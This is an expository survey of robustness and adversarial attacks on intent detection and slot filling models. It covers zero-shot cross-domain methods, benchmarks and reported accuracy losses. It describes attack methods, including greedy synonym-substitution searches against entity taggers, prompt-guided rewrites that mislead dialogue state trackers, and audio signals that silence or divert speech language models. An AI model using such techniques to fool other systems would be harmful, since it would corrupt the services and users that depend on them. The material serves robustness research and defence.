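# Adversarial attacks on slot filling and zero-shot cross-domain language understanding models

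## Intent detection, slot filling and transfer to new domains

Slot filling picks out the details of a spoken or typed request, such as the city in a weather query or the artist in a music request. Voice assistants and dialogue systems pair it with intent detection, which determines what action the user wants. Both tasks belong to spoken language understanding, and most voice systems run them on text that automatic speech recognition (ASR) has produced from audio. An adversarial attack on such a system changes the wording of a request so that the model fails, even though the meaning, and so the correct answer, can still be recovered.

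Researchers use "robust" to describe two different properties of these models. It can mean that a model still labels a request correctly despite altered input, such as a typo or a misheard word. It can also mean that a model trained on some domains, such as weather and restaurants, transfers to a domain with no labelled training data. A model might cope with every typo in a weather query and still miss the slots in a request for a taxi, so evidence for one property is weak evidence for the other.

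### One request and its labels

*Contrastive Zero-Shot Learning for Cross-Domain Slot Filling with Adversarial Attack* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the task with the request "play portsmouth by paul smith on google music". Its intent, a single label for the whole utterance, is to play music. Its three slots, or typed details, are the track ("portsmouth"), the artist ("paul smith") and the service ("google music"). A model marks the slots by giving every word a BIO tag, which is B for the first word of a slot, I for any later word in it and O for a word outside any slot.

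| play | portsmouth | by | paul | smith | on | google | music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | B-track | O | B-artist | I-artist | O | B-service | I-service |

The example is less easy than it looks. Portsmouth is a city, and only the words around it make it a song.

Early systems handled intent and slots separately, or in a pipeline where a mistake in the first step spoiled the second. Weld, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models*, trace the move from there to joint models, which predict both at once because each carries information about the other: a request that contains a track and an artist is probably about playing music. A typical design comes from Chen, Zhuo and Wang (2019), in *BERT for Joint Intent Classification and Slot Filling*. BERT is a neural network, pre-trained on books and Wikipedia, that turns each word of a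 sentence into a vector reflecting its context. A network in this role is called an encoder, and here the two tasks share one. The vector $h_1$, which belongs to a special marker placed before the first word, goes to an intent classifier, $y^i = \mathrm{softmax}(W^i h_1 + b^i)$. Each word's own vector $h_n$ goes to a slot tagger, $y^s_n = \mathrm{softmax}(W^s h_n + b^s)$. (Softmax turns raw scores into probabilities.) Training then maximises the product of the two parts,

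$$p(y^i, y^s \mid x) = p(y^i \mid x) \prod_n p(y^s_n \mid x),$$

so the intent and the tags influence each other only through the encoder they share.

Joint training brought a small gain on SNIPS, one of the two standard data sets. Training separately lowered the slot score from 97.0 to 95.8 and intent accuracy from 98.6 to 98.0. For comparison, the joint model's slot score moved between 96.0 and 97.0 when Chen and colleagues varied the length of training from 10 to 40 passes over the data.

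### What the scores count

Intent accuracy is the share of utterances that receive the right intent. A model can find a slot but get its boundaries wrong, so slot F1 counts a predicted slot as correct only if its first word, last word and type all match those of a true slot. Precision ($P$) is the share of predicted slots that are correct, recall ($R$) is the share of true slots that the model found, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$.

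Suppose a model tags the Portsmouth request correctly except that it leaves "music" out of the service slot. Two of its three predicted slots are correct and it has found two of the three true ones, so F1 is 0.67, even though only one word in eight has the wrong tag. Some papers count words instead of whole slots, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of four words out of five, and an F1 of 0.89 for the same mistake.

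Whole-sentence accuracy, which Weld and colleagues call semantic accuracy, gives credit only when the intent and every tag are right, so the same request scores zero. It is the measure closest to what a user experiences, and it falls much faster than the others. The joint BERT model reached a slot F1 of 97.0 on SNIPS but a whole-sentence accuracy of 92.8, so about one request in fourteen contained an error. On ATIS, the other standard data set, the figures were 96.1 and 88.2.

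### ATIS and SNIPS

ATIS, the Air Travel Information System collection, dates from 1990 and consists of spoken questions about flights, fares and airports. The usual split has 4,478 training utterances, 500 for development and 893 for testing, with 21 intents and well over a hundred slot labels. Weld and colleagues note that three quarters of the utterances share one intent, so a system that always guessed that intent would be right about three quarters of the time. They also report two audits of the annotation. Tur and colleagues in 2010 put the rate of wrong slot labels at 8.4%, and Béchet and Raymond in 2018 estimated that about 2.5% of utterances carried wrong slot tags. In one recurring error, annotators labelled a city at its first mention but not at its second. The best reported slot F1 is above 98, so some of the remaining errors are probably correct predictions scored against wrong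 labels.

Coucke, Saade and colleagues (2018) released SNIPS, a newer and broader dataset, in *Snips Voice Platform*. It contains more than 16,000 requests in seven intents, written by crowd workers. Each worker received an intent and a set of slot values and wrote a sentence around them, and at least two of three other workers had to confirm the sentence's wording, spelling and intent. This procedure produces reliable labels but also unusually clean text, so a high score on SNIPS is weak evidence of how well a model handles the misspelled or misheard requests of real users.

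Chen and colleagues list 72 slot labels for SNIPS, while papers on transfer count 39 slot types. The first number is larger because most slot types have both a B and an I tag. Eleven of the 39 types occur in more than one domain, and the other 28 in only one.

| Domain | Example request | Slot types shared with other domains | Slot types found only here |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayMusic | Play the last track from Beyoncé off Spotify | artist, music item, playlist, sort | track, album, service, genre, year |
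| AddToPlaylist | Add Diamonds to my roadtrip playlist | artist, music item, playlist | entity name, playlist owner |
| GetWeather | Is it windy in Boston, MA right now? | city, state, country, time range, spatial relation | condition description, condition temperature, current location, geographic point of interest |
| BookRestaurant | I want to book a highly rated restaurant in Paris tomorrow night | city, state, country, time range, spatial relation, sort | cuisine, restaurant name, restaurant type, served dish, facility, party size (number and description), point of interest |
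| RateBook | Give 6 stars to Of Mice and Men | object name, object type | rating value, rating unit, best rating, object select, part of series |
| SearchCreativeWork | Find me the I, Robot television show | object name, object type | none |
| FindScreeningEvent | Check the showtimes for Wonder Woman in Paris | object type, time range, spatial relation | movie name, movie type, location name, object location type |

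Weld and colleagues argued in 2021 that both data sets had little use left for ordinary supervised tests. Researchers kept using them, and SNIPS also became a test of transfer.

### The zero-shot test

The standard transfer test on SNIPS holds out one of the seven domains as the target. A model trains on the other six, the source domains, and then labels requests from the target. Researchers repeat this for each domain and average the slot F1. The test is zero-shot because the model trains on no labelled utterances from the target. Each SNIPS domain has exactly one intent, so holding out a domain also removes its intent, and these papers score only the slots.

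*Adaptive End-to-End Metric Learning for Zero-Shot Cross-Domain Slot Filling* (2023) defines seen and unseen slots formally. If $\Omega_S$ is the set of slot types in the source domains and $\Omega_T$ the set in the target domain, the seen slots are $\Omega_S \cap \Omega_T$ and the unseen slots are the rest of $\Omega_T$. With PlayMusic held out, the Portsmouth request contains one seen slot, artist, which also occurs in AddToPlaylist, and two unseen slots, track and service. SearchCreativeWork has no unseen slots, so its score measures only whether a model recognises familiar slots in unfamiliar sentences. This is still difficult, because the things that count as an object type in a book rating differ from those in a search for films. The papers also report separate seen and unseen scores, but they group whole utterances rather than individual slots.

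The usual "zero-shot" set-up still uses some labelled data from the target domain. In *Coach*, Liu, Winata and colleagues (2020) set aside 500 labelled target utterances to choose the best version of each model, and He and colleagues followed them by tuning their settings on the same kind of sample. No model was trained on these utterances, but a developer with no labelled data in the target domain could not have chosen models or settings this way. *HiCoLoRA* (2025) reports a stricter test, in which models trained on ATIS label SNIPS and vice versa, with no adjustment to the target data set.

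### Recognising a slot from its description

An ordinary slot tagger chooses from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot output "service" if that label is missing from the list. *Towards Zero-Shot Frame Semantic Parsing for Domain Scaling* (Bapna, Tür and colleagues, 2017) avoids this limit by making the slot part of the input. Its Concept Tagger receives a sentence and a short description of a slot, such as "departure time", and predicts only where that slot occurs in the sentence.

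A bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence forwards and backwards, produces a vector for each word. The model averages the word embeddings of the description (an embedding is a vector learned from how a word is used in large amounts of text) and combines that average with every word vector. A second LSTM and a softmax then label each word B, I or O. The system repeats this for each slot type to label a whole request. For a new domain, a developer only has to write new descriptions, which the model can use to the extent that their embeddings resemble those of the descriptions it trained on.

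Bapna and colleagues collected requests in ten domains and scored their tagger by word-level F1, a more lenient measure, because the crowd workers had marked slot boundaries inconsistently. With no training data from the target domain, average scores ranged from 0.04 for taxi fares to 0.56 for appointments and restaurant reservations. The slot "appointment time" reached 0.84, close to the 0.89 reached after 500 examples, because the model had learned about departure times and reservation times from other domains. "Pickup location" scored only 0.05. Bapna and colleagues suspected that the phrase had a poor embedding and that the model confused the slot with the neighbouring "drop off location".

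A slot description can also mislead, since the field "depart" holds a date on one travel website and a city on another. Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Zero-Shot Cross-Domain Slot Filling with Example Values*, therefore gave the model a few sample values along with the description, such as the names of streaming services for the slot "service". Their Robust Zero-shot Tagger computes a vector for each sample value and, for each word in the sentence, averages these vectors weighted by their similarity to the word. It then tags the word using this average, the word vector and the description vector. Training pairs each sentence with slots it contains and slots it lacks, in a ratio of one to three. For "Play Imagine on iHeart Radio", the model should mark "iHeart Radio" when given the slot "service", and tag every word O (outside the slot) when given "time range". "Robust" in the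 title refers to handling mismatched slot names between websites, and Shah and colleagues did not alter any of the test requests.

A tagger given two sample values per slot reached an average slot F1 of 40.6 on SNIPS, compared with 37.7 for the Concept Tagger. The sample values helped mostly on slots whose values look alike. On the unseen slot "cuisine" the score rose from 27 to 53, but on names of books, films and playlists, which can be almost any string of words, all the models scored within five points of one another. Both taggers scored about 87 when trained on all the target data, so without labels in the new domain they lost more than half of their F1, even though every test sentence was clean.

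When a model predicts one slot type at a time, nothing stops it from giving the same word two labels. PlayMusic has nine slot types, so the model processes each request nine times and may label "Portsmouth" as both a track and an album. Liu and colleagues call this the multiple prediction problem. In their example, a one-stage tagger could mark "tune" both as a music item and as part of a playlist name. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that overlapping predictions might reduce accuracy and that the method is slow for intents with many slots.

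### Finding the span first: Coach

Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the steps. Their model, Coach (for "coarse-to-fine approach"), first identifies which words form a slot of any type and then predicts the type.

In the first step a bidirectional LSTM reads the sentence and assigns plain B, I and O tags with no types attached. A conditional random field, a layer that scores the tag sequence as a whole, sits on top and discourages impossible sequences such as an I straight after an O. For the Portsmouth request the ideal output is O B O B I O B I. In the second step another LSTM compresses the word vectors of each span into a single vector $r_k$. The model compares $r_k$ with a matrix $M_{desc}$ that holds one row per slot type, each row being the sum of the embeddings of the words in that slot's description:

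$$s_k = M_{desc} \cdot r_k .$$

The model compares each candidate span with the slot prototypes, vectors that each represent one slot type, and assigns the span the type with the highest score. Because each span receives exactly one type, the multiple prediction problem does not arise. The first step also learns from the slots of all six source domains together, and Liu and colleagues credit this for the model's ability to capture a long value such as "latin dance cardio" in full.

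Coach has a second component, template regularization, which addresses the change in sentence patterns between domains. A template is an utterance with slot names in place of slot values. The correct template of the running example is "play track by artist on service", and a wrong one, with random slot names, is "play city by album on object name". During training the model encodes the utterance as a vector $R^u$, the correct template as $R^r$ and a wrong template as $R^w$, and adds two terms to its loss:

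$$L^r = \mathrm{MSE}(R^u, R^r), \qquad L^w = -\beta\,\mathrm{MSE}(R^u, R^w),$$

where MSE is the mean squared distance and $\beta$ is 1. The first term pulls an utterance towards its correct template. The second pushes it away from the wrong ones, of which there are two per utterance. For the first few epochs only the template vectors move, so that similar templates end up close together before the utterances start to follow them. Nothing in $L^w$ limits how far apart the vectors may drift, since a larger distance always lowers the loss. The contrastive losses of later papers, which also pull matching representations together and push others apart, can avoid this with a margin.

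Average slot F1 on SNIPS was 35.8 for Coach and 37.4 for Coach with template regularization, against 32.9 for the Robust Zero-shot Tagger and 30.6 for the Concept Tagger. Template regularization added more than five points on AddToPlaylist but lost more than three on RateBook. Liu and colleagues re-implemented both older taggers, and their versions scored seven to eight points below the figures Shah and colleagues had published for the same data set. The two groups used different word embeddings and test splits, which may explain the gap. The gap is larger than the 4.5-point lead of Coach with template regularization over the better re-implemented tagger, so scores in this field are much more reliable for comparisons within one paper than between papers.

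In the two-step design, the second step cannot recover a span that the first misses, and the first step uses no description of the new domain's slots. He and colleagues made this their main objection to Coach. *Adaptive End-to-End Metric Learning for Zero-Shot Cross-Domain Slot Filling* adds that running the steps in sequence is slow, that the steps share little knowledge, and that description vectors do not change with the input sentence. Newer systems generate slot values as text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Zero-Shot Prompt Learning for Cross-Domain Slot Filling with Inverse Prompting*, found that they still needed a special prompting step to avoid assigning one value to several slots. Hacioglu, K E and Stolcke (2025), in *SpeechLLMs for Large-scale Contextualized Zero-shot Slot Filling*, apply language models that take speech as input, and they also treat unseen slot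 labels and robustness as areas that still need improvement.

### Four meanings of "adversarial"

Several of these papers use "adversarial" in their titles or abstracts, but the word has four different meanings across them, which have little in common except that each involves a model performing poorly at some task.

The most familiar adversarial attack changes the input text. A person or search program looks for a change to a request that makes the model fail, such as a synonym for "play" or a swapped letter in "portsmouth". A user could type the altered text, and the attacker chooses the change based on the model's mistakes. Random changes, made without regard to the model's answers, are a weaker test.

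Naturally occurring noise, such as speech recognition errors, is sometimes called adversarial too, although nobody chose it to do harm. When Coucke and colleagues fed recorded speech through their assistant, the F1 for date and time slots in one kind of weather request was 0.78, compared with 0.95 on the correct text. Defences against a deliberate attacker may not help here, because recognition errors depend on how words sound rather than on the weak points of the slot model.

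The "adversarial attack" in the title of He and colleagues' paper is a gradient perturbation. During training, the method adds a small vector to the word embeddings, in the direction that most increases the model's loss, and trains the model on the result. This is what "adversarial training" usually means. The perturbed vector normally corresponds to no word, so no user could send it, and the perturbation stops when training ends. Only experiments can show whether the method protects a model against real typos and rewordings.

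In domain-adversarial learning, the adversary is part of the network being trained, and the input is unchanged. Liu and Lane (2017), in *Multi-Domain Adversarial Learning for Slot Filling in Spoken Language Understanding*, used this method to train one encoder whose features would be useful in several domains. They trained it on four data sets together (ATIS, one on restaurants and two on films) and added the adversary, a second classifier that predicts from the encoder's output which data set an utterance came from. The total loss is $L = L_y + \lambda L_d$, where $L_y$ measures slot errors and $L_d$ measures errors in predicting the domain. The domain classifier updates its own weights to reduce $L_d$. The gradient of $L_d$ changes sign before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns features that make the domain harder to predict.

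Setting $\lambda$ to 0.01 raised slot F1 on the combined test set only slightly, from 76.0 to 76.6, with small improvements on three data sets and a small loss on the restaurant data. With $\lambda$ at 1.0, F1 fell to 66.7. A likely reason is that the four data sets share almost no slot labels (191 of 194 are distinct), so an encoder that removed domain information would also remove information needed to choose the label. Even the model without the domain loss made errors on ATIS by choosing a label of similar meaning from another data set. Liu and Lane trained on labelled sentences from all four domains and tested on unaltered text, so their experiment involved neither a zero-shot domain nor an attack.

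## How altered utterances are made and how far they lower accuracy

Researchers test robustness by changing the text of labelled utterances and scoring a trained model on them. The model has usually been trained on the same domains, so these tests generally do not measure transfer to new ones. Most of the tests date from 2019 to 2023 and used BERT or older recurrent networks, so their scores apply to that generation of models.

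A changed utterance is useful only if its correct labels are still known. The intent label stays correct as long as the meaning does not change, but adding, removing or reordering words changes the sequence of slot tags. The examples below show the main kinds of change in a shortened version of the Portsmouth request.

| Change | Request | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| None | play portsmouth by paul smith | O B-track O B-artist I-artist |
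| Typo | play portsmuoth by paul smith | O B-track O B-artist I-artist |
| Synonym | start portsmouth by paul smith | O B-track O B-artist I-artist |
| New slot value | play portsmouth by beyoncé | O B-track O B-artist |
| Paraphrase | put on paul smith 's portsmouth | O O B-artist I-artist O B-track |
| Filler | play portsmouth by paul smith right now | O B-track O B-artist I-artist O O |
| Self-correction | play portsmouth by beyoncé sorry i mean paul smith | O B-track O O O O O B-artist I-artist |
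| Misrecognition | play ports mouth by paul smith | O B-track I-track O B-artist I-artist |

### Typos, synonyms and new slot values

A misspelling normally leaves the number of words unchanged, so each word keeps its tag. In *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021) misspelled 15% of the words in the ATIS and SNIPS test sets, using real human errors ("flite" for "flight"). They also put every test utterance in capitals. Trained staff added the other kinds of noise, which were abbreviations ("2" for "to"), synonyms, paraphrases, different word forms and, for ATIS, punctuation. The staff changed only the carrier phrase, meaning the words outside the slots, so the slot values kept their labels. In "book a flight from San Jose to NYC", they could rewrite "book a flight" but not "San Jose" or "NYC".

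Automatic synonym replacement takes less effort but is less reliable. Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *NATURE*, hid one word of an utterance, used BERT to fill the gap, and kept a suggestion with the same part of speech as the hidden word. BERT's suggestions fit the sentence but need not be synonyms. For example, its candidates for "quickly" included "slow". The replaced word can also be part of a slot value, in which case the new word keeps the old word's tag.

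*Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a toolkit called LAUG and applies it to MultiWOZ and Frames, two collections of dialogues in which users search for and book things such as trains and hotels. LAUG's slot-value replacement deliberately exchanges a slot value for another of the same type that the model has not seen, such as "Liverpool" for "Cambridge", and rewrites the label to match. If the new value has fewer words, the label sequence loses an I tag, as in the Beyoncé example. LAUG's other word edits swap, insert, delete or replace words only outside the slot values.

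### Paraphrases

A paraphrase can rearrange the sentence, so a program cannot copy the tags position by position. LAUG avoids part of the problem by generating the new sentence from the labels. Given, for example, the destination Cambridge and the arrival time 20:45, a language model writes a request for a train. Fuzzy string matching then locates the values in the output and restores any that the model distorted, and a filter removes sentences with missing or extra information. The paraphrases changed 74% of the words in MultiWOZ utterances but only 13% of the slot values.

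In *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues (2019) paraphrased requests about weather and alarms by back-translation, translating them into Czech or Spanish and then back into English. This turned "restart alarm for school" into "reboot the alarm for school". They produced more paraphrases with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, by adding noise to its internal representation of the sentence. Human annotators relabelled the test paraphrases. There were too many training paraphrases to relabel by hand, so each kept its original intent label and the existing model tagged its slots, which can teach a model its own mistakes. Sengupta and colleagues back-translated their training data through Chinese and tagged a slot in the new sentence only if the original value reappeared there, ignoring capitals.

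### Hesitations and misheard words

LAUG adds four kinds of disfluency: filled pauses ("um"), repeated words, false starts ("I just") and self-corrections. A model trained on recorded telephone conversations predicts where pauses and repeats would naturally occur. Each slot value is treated as a single unit so that fillers can't split it, and the added words are tagged O. In a self-correction, the user first gives a wrong value of the right type, as in "Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge", and only the second city counts as a slot. NATURE uses simpler fillers, such as "okay so" at the start of a request, "like" beside the verb, or "if you can" at the end.

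LAUG imitates speech recognition errors by converting a written utterance to synthetic speech and transcribing it with DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser. "Leicester" may become "lester", "for 3 people" may become "free people", and "13:45" may become "thirteen forty five". LAUG then converts number words back to digits, searches for a string that resembles each original slot value, and attaches the slot's label to any match.

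This makes the test milder than real use in two ways. A model gets full marks for tagging "lester" as the destination, although the assistant would still have to work out that the user meant Leicester. When the recogniser garbles a value beyond recognition, the program discards its label, so the model isn't penalised for missing the slots with the worst errors.

Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues rejected simulated recognition for slot filling because the word-by-word labels may no longer match the text. Their alternative, the "speako", replaces one word with the word closest to it in phonetic spelling, so that "watch" becomes "which". This keeps the labels aligned but cannot produce merged or divided words such as "free people". Newer voice interfaces make it even harder to realign labels. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) describes transcription models that rewrite what the user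 said, so the text may be fluent but differ from the spoken words.

### Random changes and worst-case search

LAUG's edits are random in the sense that they are chosen without reference to the model under test. Sengupta and colleagues' staff also wrote their changes without using a model, but aimed to reproduce the noise that real users generate. Both methods estimate how much accuracy a model loses on typical noise. A worst-case search instead tries many edits on the same utterance and keeps the one that most degrades the model's output, which shows whether a damaging version exists. Almost every request can have such a version even when the model's average loss is small.

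Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues built two test sets, Random and Hard. For the Random set, they applied one of ten operators, chosen at random, to each utterance and averaged the results over ten such draws. For the Hard set, they used a BERT model to find the operator that left it least confident in the correct answer for each utterance. They then tested two other models on the Hard set. This attack is limited because it chooses from only ten operators per utterance and doesn't use the tested models to make that choice.

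Einolghozati and colleagues also selected paraphrases by their effect on the model. They generated up to five paraphrases of each sentence with each system and kept only those that changed the model's predicted intent. They called the result adversarial only in a broad sense, because the paraphrases were not generated to fool the model.

*On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020) describes the greedy procedure that a full search usually follows. The attacker deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the model's confidence falls. Starting with the highest-ranked word, the attacker then tries every permitted edit, keeps the most damaging, and moves to the next word until the prediction changes or the budget runs out. Beam search follows several promising sequences of edits in parallel, and a genetic algorithm combines and mutates them.

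Few researchers have aimed such a search at slot taggers. The nearest well-documented case concerns named entity recognition, which uses the same BIO tags to mark names of people, places or diseases in ordinary text. Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, attacked one entity at a time by replacing words around it with synonyms. Let $F_Y(X)$ be the model's raw score for the correct label $Y$ of a word in the entity, given the sentence $X$, and let $X_{-w}$ be the sentence without the word $w$. The importance of $w$ is

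$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{-w}),$$

plus, if deleting $w$ makes the model choose a wrong label $\bar{Y}$, the amount by which the score of that wrong label rises, $F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{-w}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)$. For an entity of several words the attack adds up the importance over all of them.

It then takes the most important word and collects up to 50 synonyms with the same part of speech. It discards any that alter the meaning of the sentence too much according to an automatic similarity score. Among the rest it picks one that changes the entity's labels completely or, failing that, one that does the most damage, and continues with the next word. Other entities and common function words are off limits, so the correct tags do not change. In one example, a single synonym was enough:

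| Verb used | The | Republic | of | China | (verb) | flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bought | O | B-LOC | I-LOC | I-LOC | O | O |
| purchased | O | O | O | B-LOC | O | O |

Dirkson and colleagues counted the attack as a partial success if the model still found a place, but the wrong one. Among entities that BERT had previously labelled correctly in a standard set of news text, the search made it mislabel 36% completely and another 51% in part. On a set of social media text, the figures were 42% and 52%. Replacing one word was enough in more than three quarters of cases. Slot taggers are similar enough to these models that they likely have similar weaknesses, but the percentages may differ because requests to an assistant are shorter and more formulaic than news text.

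As late as 2023, *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference* found only a few attacks designed for entity taggers. In spoken language understanding, *Balanced Joint Adversarial Training for Robust Intent Detection and Slot Filling* (Cao, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) generated adversarial examples for both tasks together, mainly to train on them.

*PromptAttack* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to an attack on slots in dialogue. It targets dialogue state trackers, which record the slot values a user has given so far. The method hides some words outside the slot values, and a language model fills the gaps under the influence of a misleading prompt, such as a statement that the price range is "expensive" when the user said "cheap". In a stronger version, the prompt is a series of vectors tuned to raise a tracker's loss. The attacker then deletes the prompt, so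 the tracker receives only the rewritten request.

Joint goal accuracy counts a turn as correct only if every slot value is right. The learned attack lowered it from 61.3 to 52.0 for a tracker called TripPy, while LAUG's word edits lowered it only to 60.5 and its paraphrases to 60.3. LAUG's disfluencies, which need no learning, lowered it to 56.5. For another tracker, TRADE, the disfluencies lowered accuracy from 49.4 to 31.7, while the strongest version of the learned attack lowered it to 35.7. An attack designed for one model is therefore not always the most damaging for another.

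Average and worst-case results still differ in current work. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), random typos and mixed noise lowered the accuracy of a model called Jev by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, while an attack on another model, Laya, reversed confident intent decisions with a few typos.

Attackers can also alter the sound rather than the text. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, added faint noise to recordings and made a speech classifier give a wrong answer of their choice 87% of the time, without access to the model's parameters. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) uses a single audio signal, played before any recording, to silence a speech language model or divert it to another task. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) targets the output of speech recognisers. None of these attacks targets slots, so there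 is little direct evidence of how far an audio attack could lower slot F1.

### Losses under natural noise

Sengupta and colleagues tested the joint BERT model of Chen and colleagues. Their staff could not find a suitable change for every utterance, so the researchers compared each noisy set with the clean versions of the same utterances. The first row of the table shows the average scores on these clean sets.

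| Change | ATIS intent accuracy | ATIS slot F1 | SNIPS intent accuracy | SNIPS slot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 94.5 | 98.3 | 97.0 |
| Word forms | 97.4 | 94.7 | 98.0 | 96.5 |
| Synonyms | 76.8 | 91.0 | 98.5 | 96.3 |
| Paraphrases | 77.8 | 89.8 | 98.5 | 94.9 |
| Punctuation | 98.9 | 87.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Misspellings | 97.4 | 86.5 | 98.7 | 91.2 |
| Abbreviations | 85.5 | 78.0 | 97.6 | 88.1 |
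| All capitals | 72.2 | 22.7 | 23.3 | 5.0 |

Sengupta and colleagues reported average losses of 13.5 points in intent accuracy and 18.9 points in slot F1. Changes in capitalization account for much of both losses. Excluding those changes, the average slot loss is 6.5 points on ATIS and 3.6 on SNIPS, and the average intent loss is about 9 points on ATIS and close to zero on SNIPS.

The model fails on capitals because this version of BERT is case-sensitive and has few capitalised words in its vocabulary. It breaks "WOULD" into "W", "O", "U" and "LD", for example. Lower-casing all text, in training and in use, would avoid the problem. The other losses are harder to remove by cleaning the text. Some are also uncertain, because the ATIS abbreviation set has only 99 utterances and each wrong intent lowers accuracy by a full point.

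Researchers have since run similar tests on large language models. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), for example, tested slot filling. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found that lower-casing and missing punctuation barely reduced intent accuracy, but typos still reduced it.

### Losses under random and selected edits

Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues used ATIS, SNIPS and NLU-ED, a collection of about 25,000 crowd-written requests with 69 intents. Their stronger model, which is based on BERT, produced these scores on the clean, Random and Hard versions:

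| Data set | Measure | Clean | Random | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | Slot F1 | 95.7 | 91.3 | 82.3 |
| | Intent accuracy | 96.5 | 95.0 | 90.7 |
| | Whole-sentence accuracy | 86.2 | 66.5 | 34.9 |
| SNIPS | Slot F1 | 95.0 | 83.4 | 70.6 |
| | Intent accuracy | 98.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 |
| | Whole-sentence accuracy | 87.9 | 53.8 | 12.9 |
| NLU-ED | Slot F1 | 74.0 | 67.4 | 55.5 |
| | Intent accuracy | 85.1 | 76.1 | 62.7 |
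| | Whole-sentence accuracy | 67.8 | 56.8 | 38.9 |

NATURE is best known for finding that accuracy can fall by up to 40%. With a filler such as "right now" at the end of each request, whole-sentence accuracy averaged over the three data sets fell from 80.6 to 40.3, a loss of 40 points, or half of the original accuracy. The study also found larger drops: the same fillers reduced whole-sentence accuracy on SNIPS from 87.9 to 13.1, and the Hard sets lowered accuracy by 52 points on average.

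On SNIPS, the fillers hardly affected intent detection (98.3 before, 97.7 after), but slot F1 fell from 95.0 to 72.1. This is probably because many SNIPS requests end with a slot value, so the model learned to treat the last words as part of a slot and included "right now" in it. Sengupta and colleagues saw the same error with punctuation: their model tagged the full stop after "Pittsburgh" as part of the city.

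The Hard set for SNIPS is barely harder than these fillers alone (12.9 against 13.1), and more than half of it consists of them. Its low score therefore reflects one systematic weakness more than a variety of edits. The Hard set for ATIS is more mixed and lowered whole-sentence accuracy to 34.9, compared with 42.4 for the most damaging single operator.

LAUG's scores are F1 over complete labels, each combining a domain, an intent, a slot name and a value, so they do not separate intents from slots. On MultiWOZ, a BERT model scored 93.4 on clean text, 91.0 after word edits, 88.5 on paraphrases, 86.0 with disfluencies and 82.4 after simulated speech recognition. Recognition errors changed fewer words (14.5%) but more slot values (40.8%) than any other method, which helps to explain why they lowered the score most. Self-corrections accounted for about five of the seven points lost to disfluencies,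 while repeated words and false starts made almost no difference.

Liu, Takanobu and colleagues then asked people to express given requests aloud in their own words and ran the 240 recordings through DeepSpeech2. The BERT model's score fell 28 points to 65.2, compared with a fall of 11 points in the simulation. Recognition errors caused only part of the drop, since the speakers also used phrasings that the model had not been trained on. Of the model's errors, 44% involved unfamiliar wording, 29% involved features of speech, and 29% were unrelated to robustness, with some errors having several causes. Real requests combine difficulties that the synthetic tests introduce one at a time.

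Peng, Jia and Peng (2023), in *NASE*, found similar results in Chinese. All six models they tested performed significantly worse on a benchmark of natural adversarial utterances. They concluded that the models relied more on the context of a slot than on the value itself. The English results of Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues support this. Exchanging names, places and numbers for others of the same kind lowered their BERT-based model's slot F1 by 1.1 points on average, while adding fillers at the end of the request, which leaves every slot value intact, lowered it by 13.2. Relying on context is sensible when a value is new, as it often is for songs and restaurants, but it makes models vulnerable to changes in the wording around the slot.

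### Why slots usually lose more than intents

In NATURE's random test, slot scores fell by 4.4 points on ATIS and 11.6 on SNIPS, while intent scores fell by 1.5 and 2.2. Part of the gap comes from the task and its scoring. Many words in a request point to the same intent, so the model can usually identify it without one of them. A slot depends on a few words and their neighbours, and slot F1 gives no credit for a slot with a misplaced boundary. One request also contains several slots, and the model can get any of them wrong.

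Another part comes from how BERT splits words missing from its vocabulary into fragments. A misspelled word often becomes a sequence the model has never seen in a slot. Sengupta and colleagues found that misspellings barely affected intent recognition, but the model often failed to recognise "nite" as a time of day. It handled "suntday" for "sunday" better.

On some datasets the order reverses, and intent accuracy falls more than slot F1. Random edits to NLU-ED lowered intent accuracy by 9.0 points and slot F1 by 6.6. The dataset has 69 intents, many of them similar, so a changed verb is more likely to change the predicted intent. Synonyms and paraphrases had a similar effect on ATIS, where they lowered intent accuracy by about 20 points and slot F1 by only about three. Sengupta and colleagues traced this to single words that the model had learned to associate with one intent. When "plane"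 replaced "flight", for example, the model predicted a question about aircraft instead of flights. Such shortcuts are easier to learn from ATIS because its carrier phrases contain only 430 different words, half as many as those of SNIPS. The test design also matters, since the staff could change the words that signal the intent but not the slot values.

Peng and colleagues found that unfamiliar intents also led to slot errors, which they attributed to training intent detection and slot filling jointly.

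### Edits that change the correct answer

The main objection to all these tests is that some edits change what the user is asking for. If a "paraphrase" turns "cancel the alarm" into "pause the alarm", a model is right to change its prediction, but the test counts the change as a failure. In one of NATURE's examples, "add tune to sxsw fresh playlist", the synonym operator replaced "add" with "play", a different action with its own intent in SNIPS. Another example changes "fresh" to "cool", which alters the name of the playlist.

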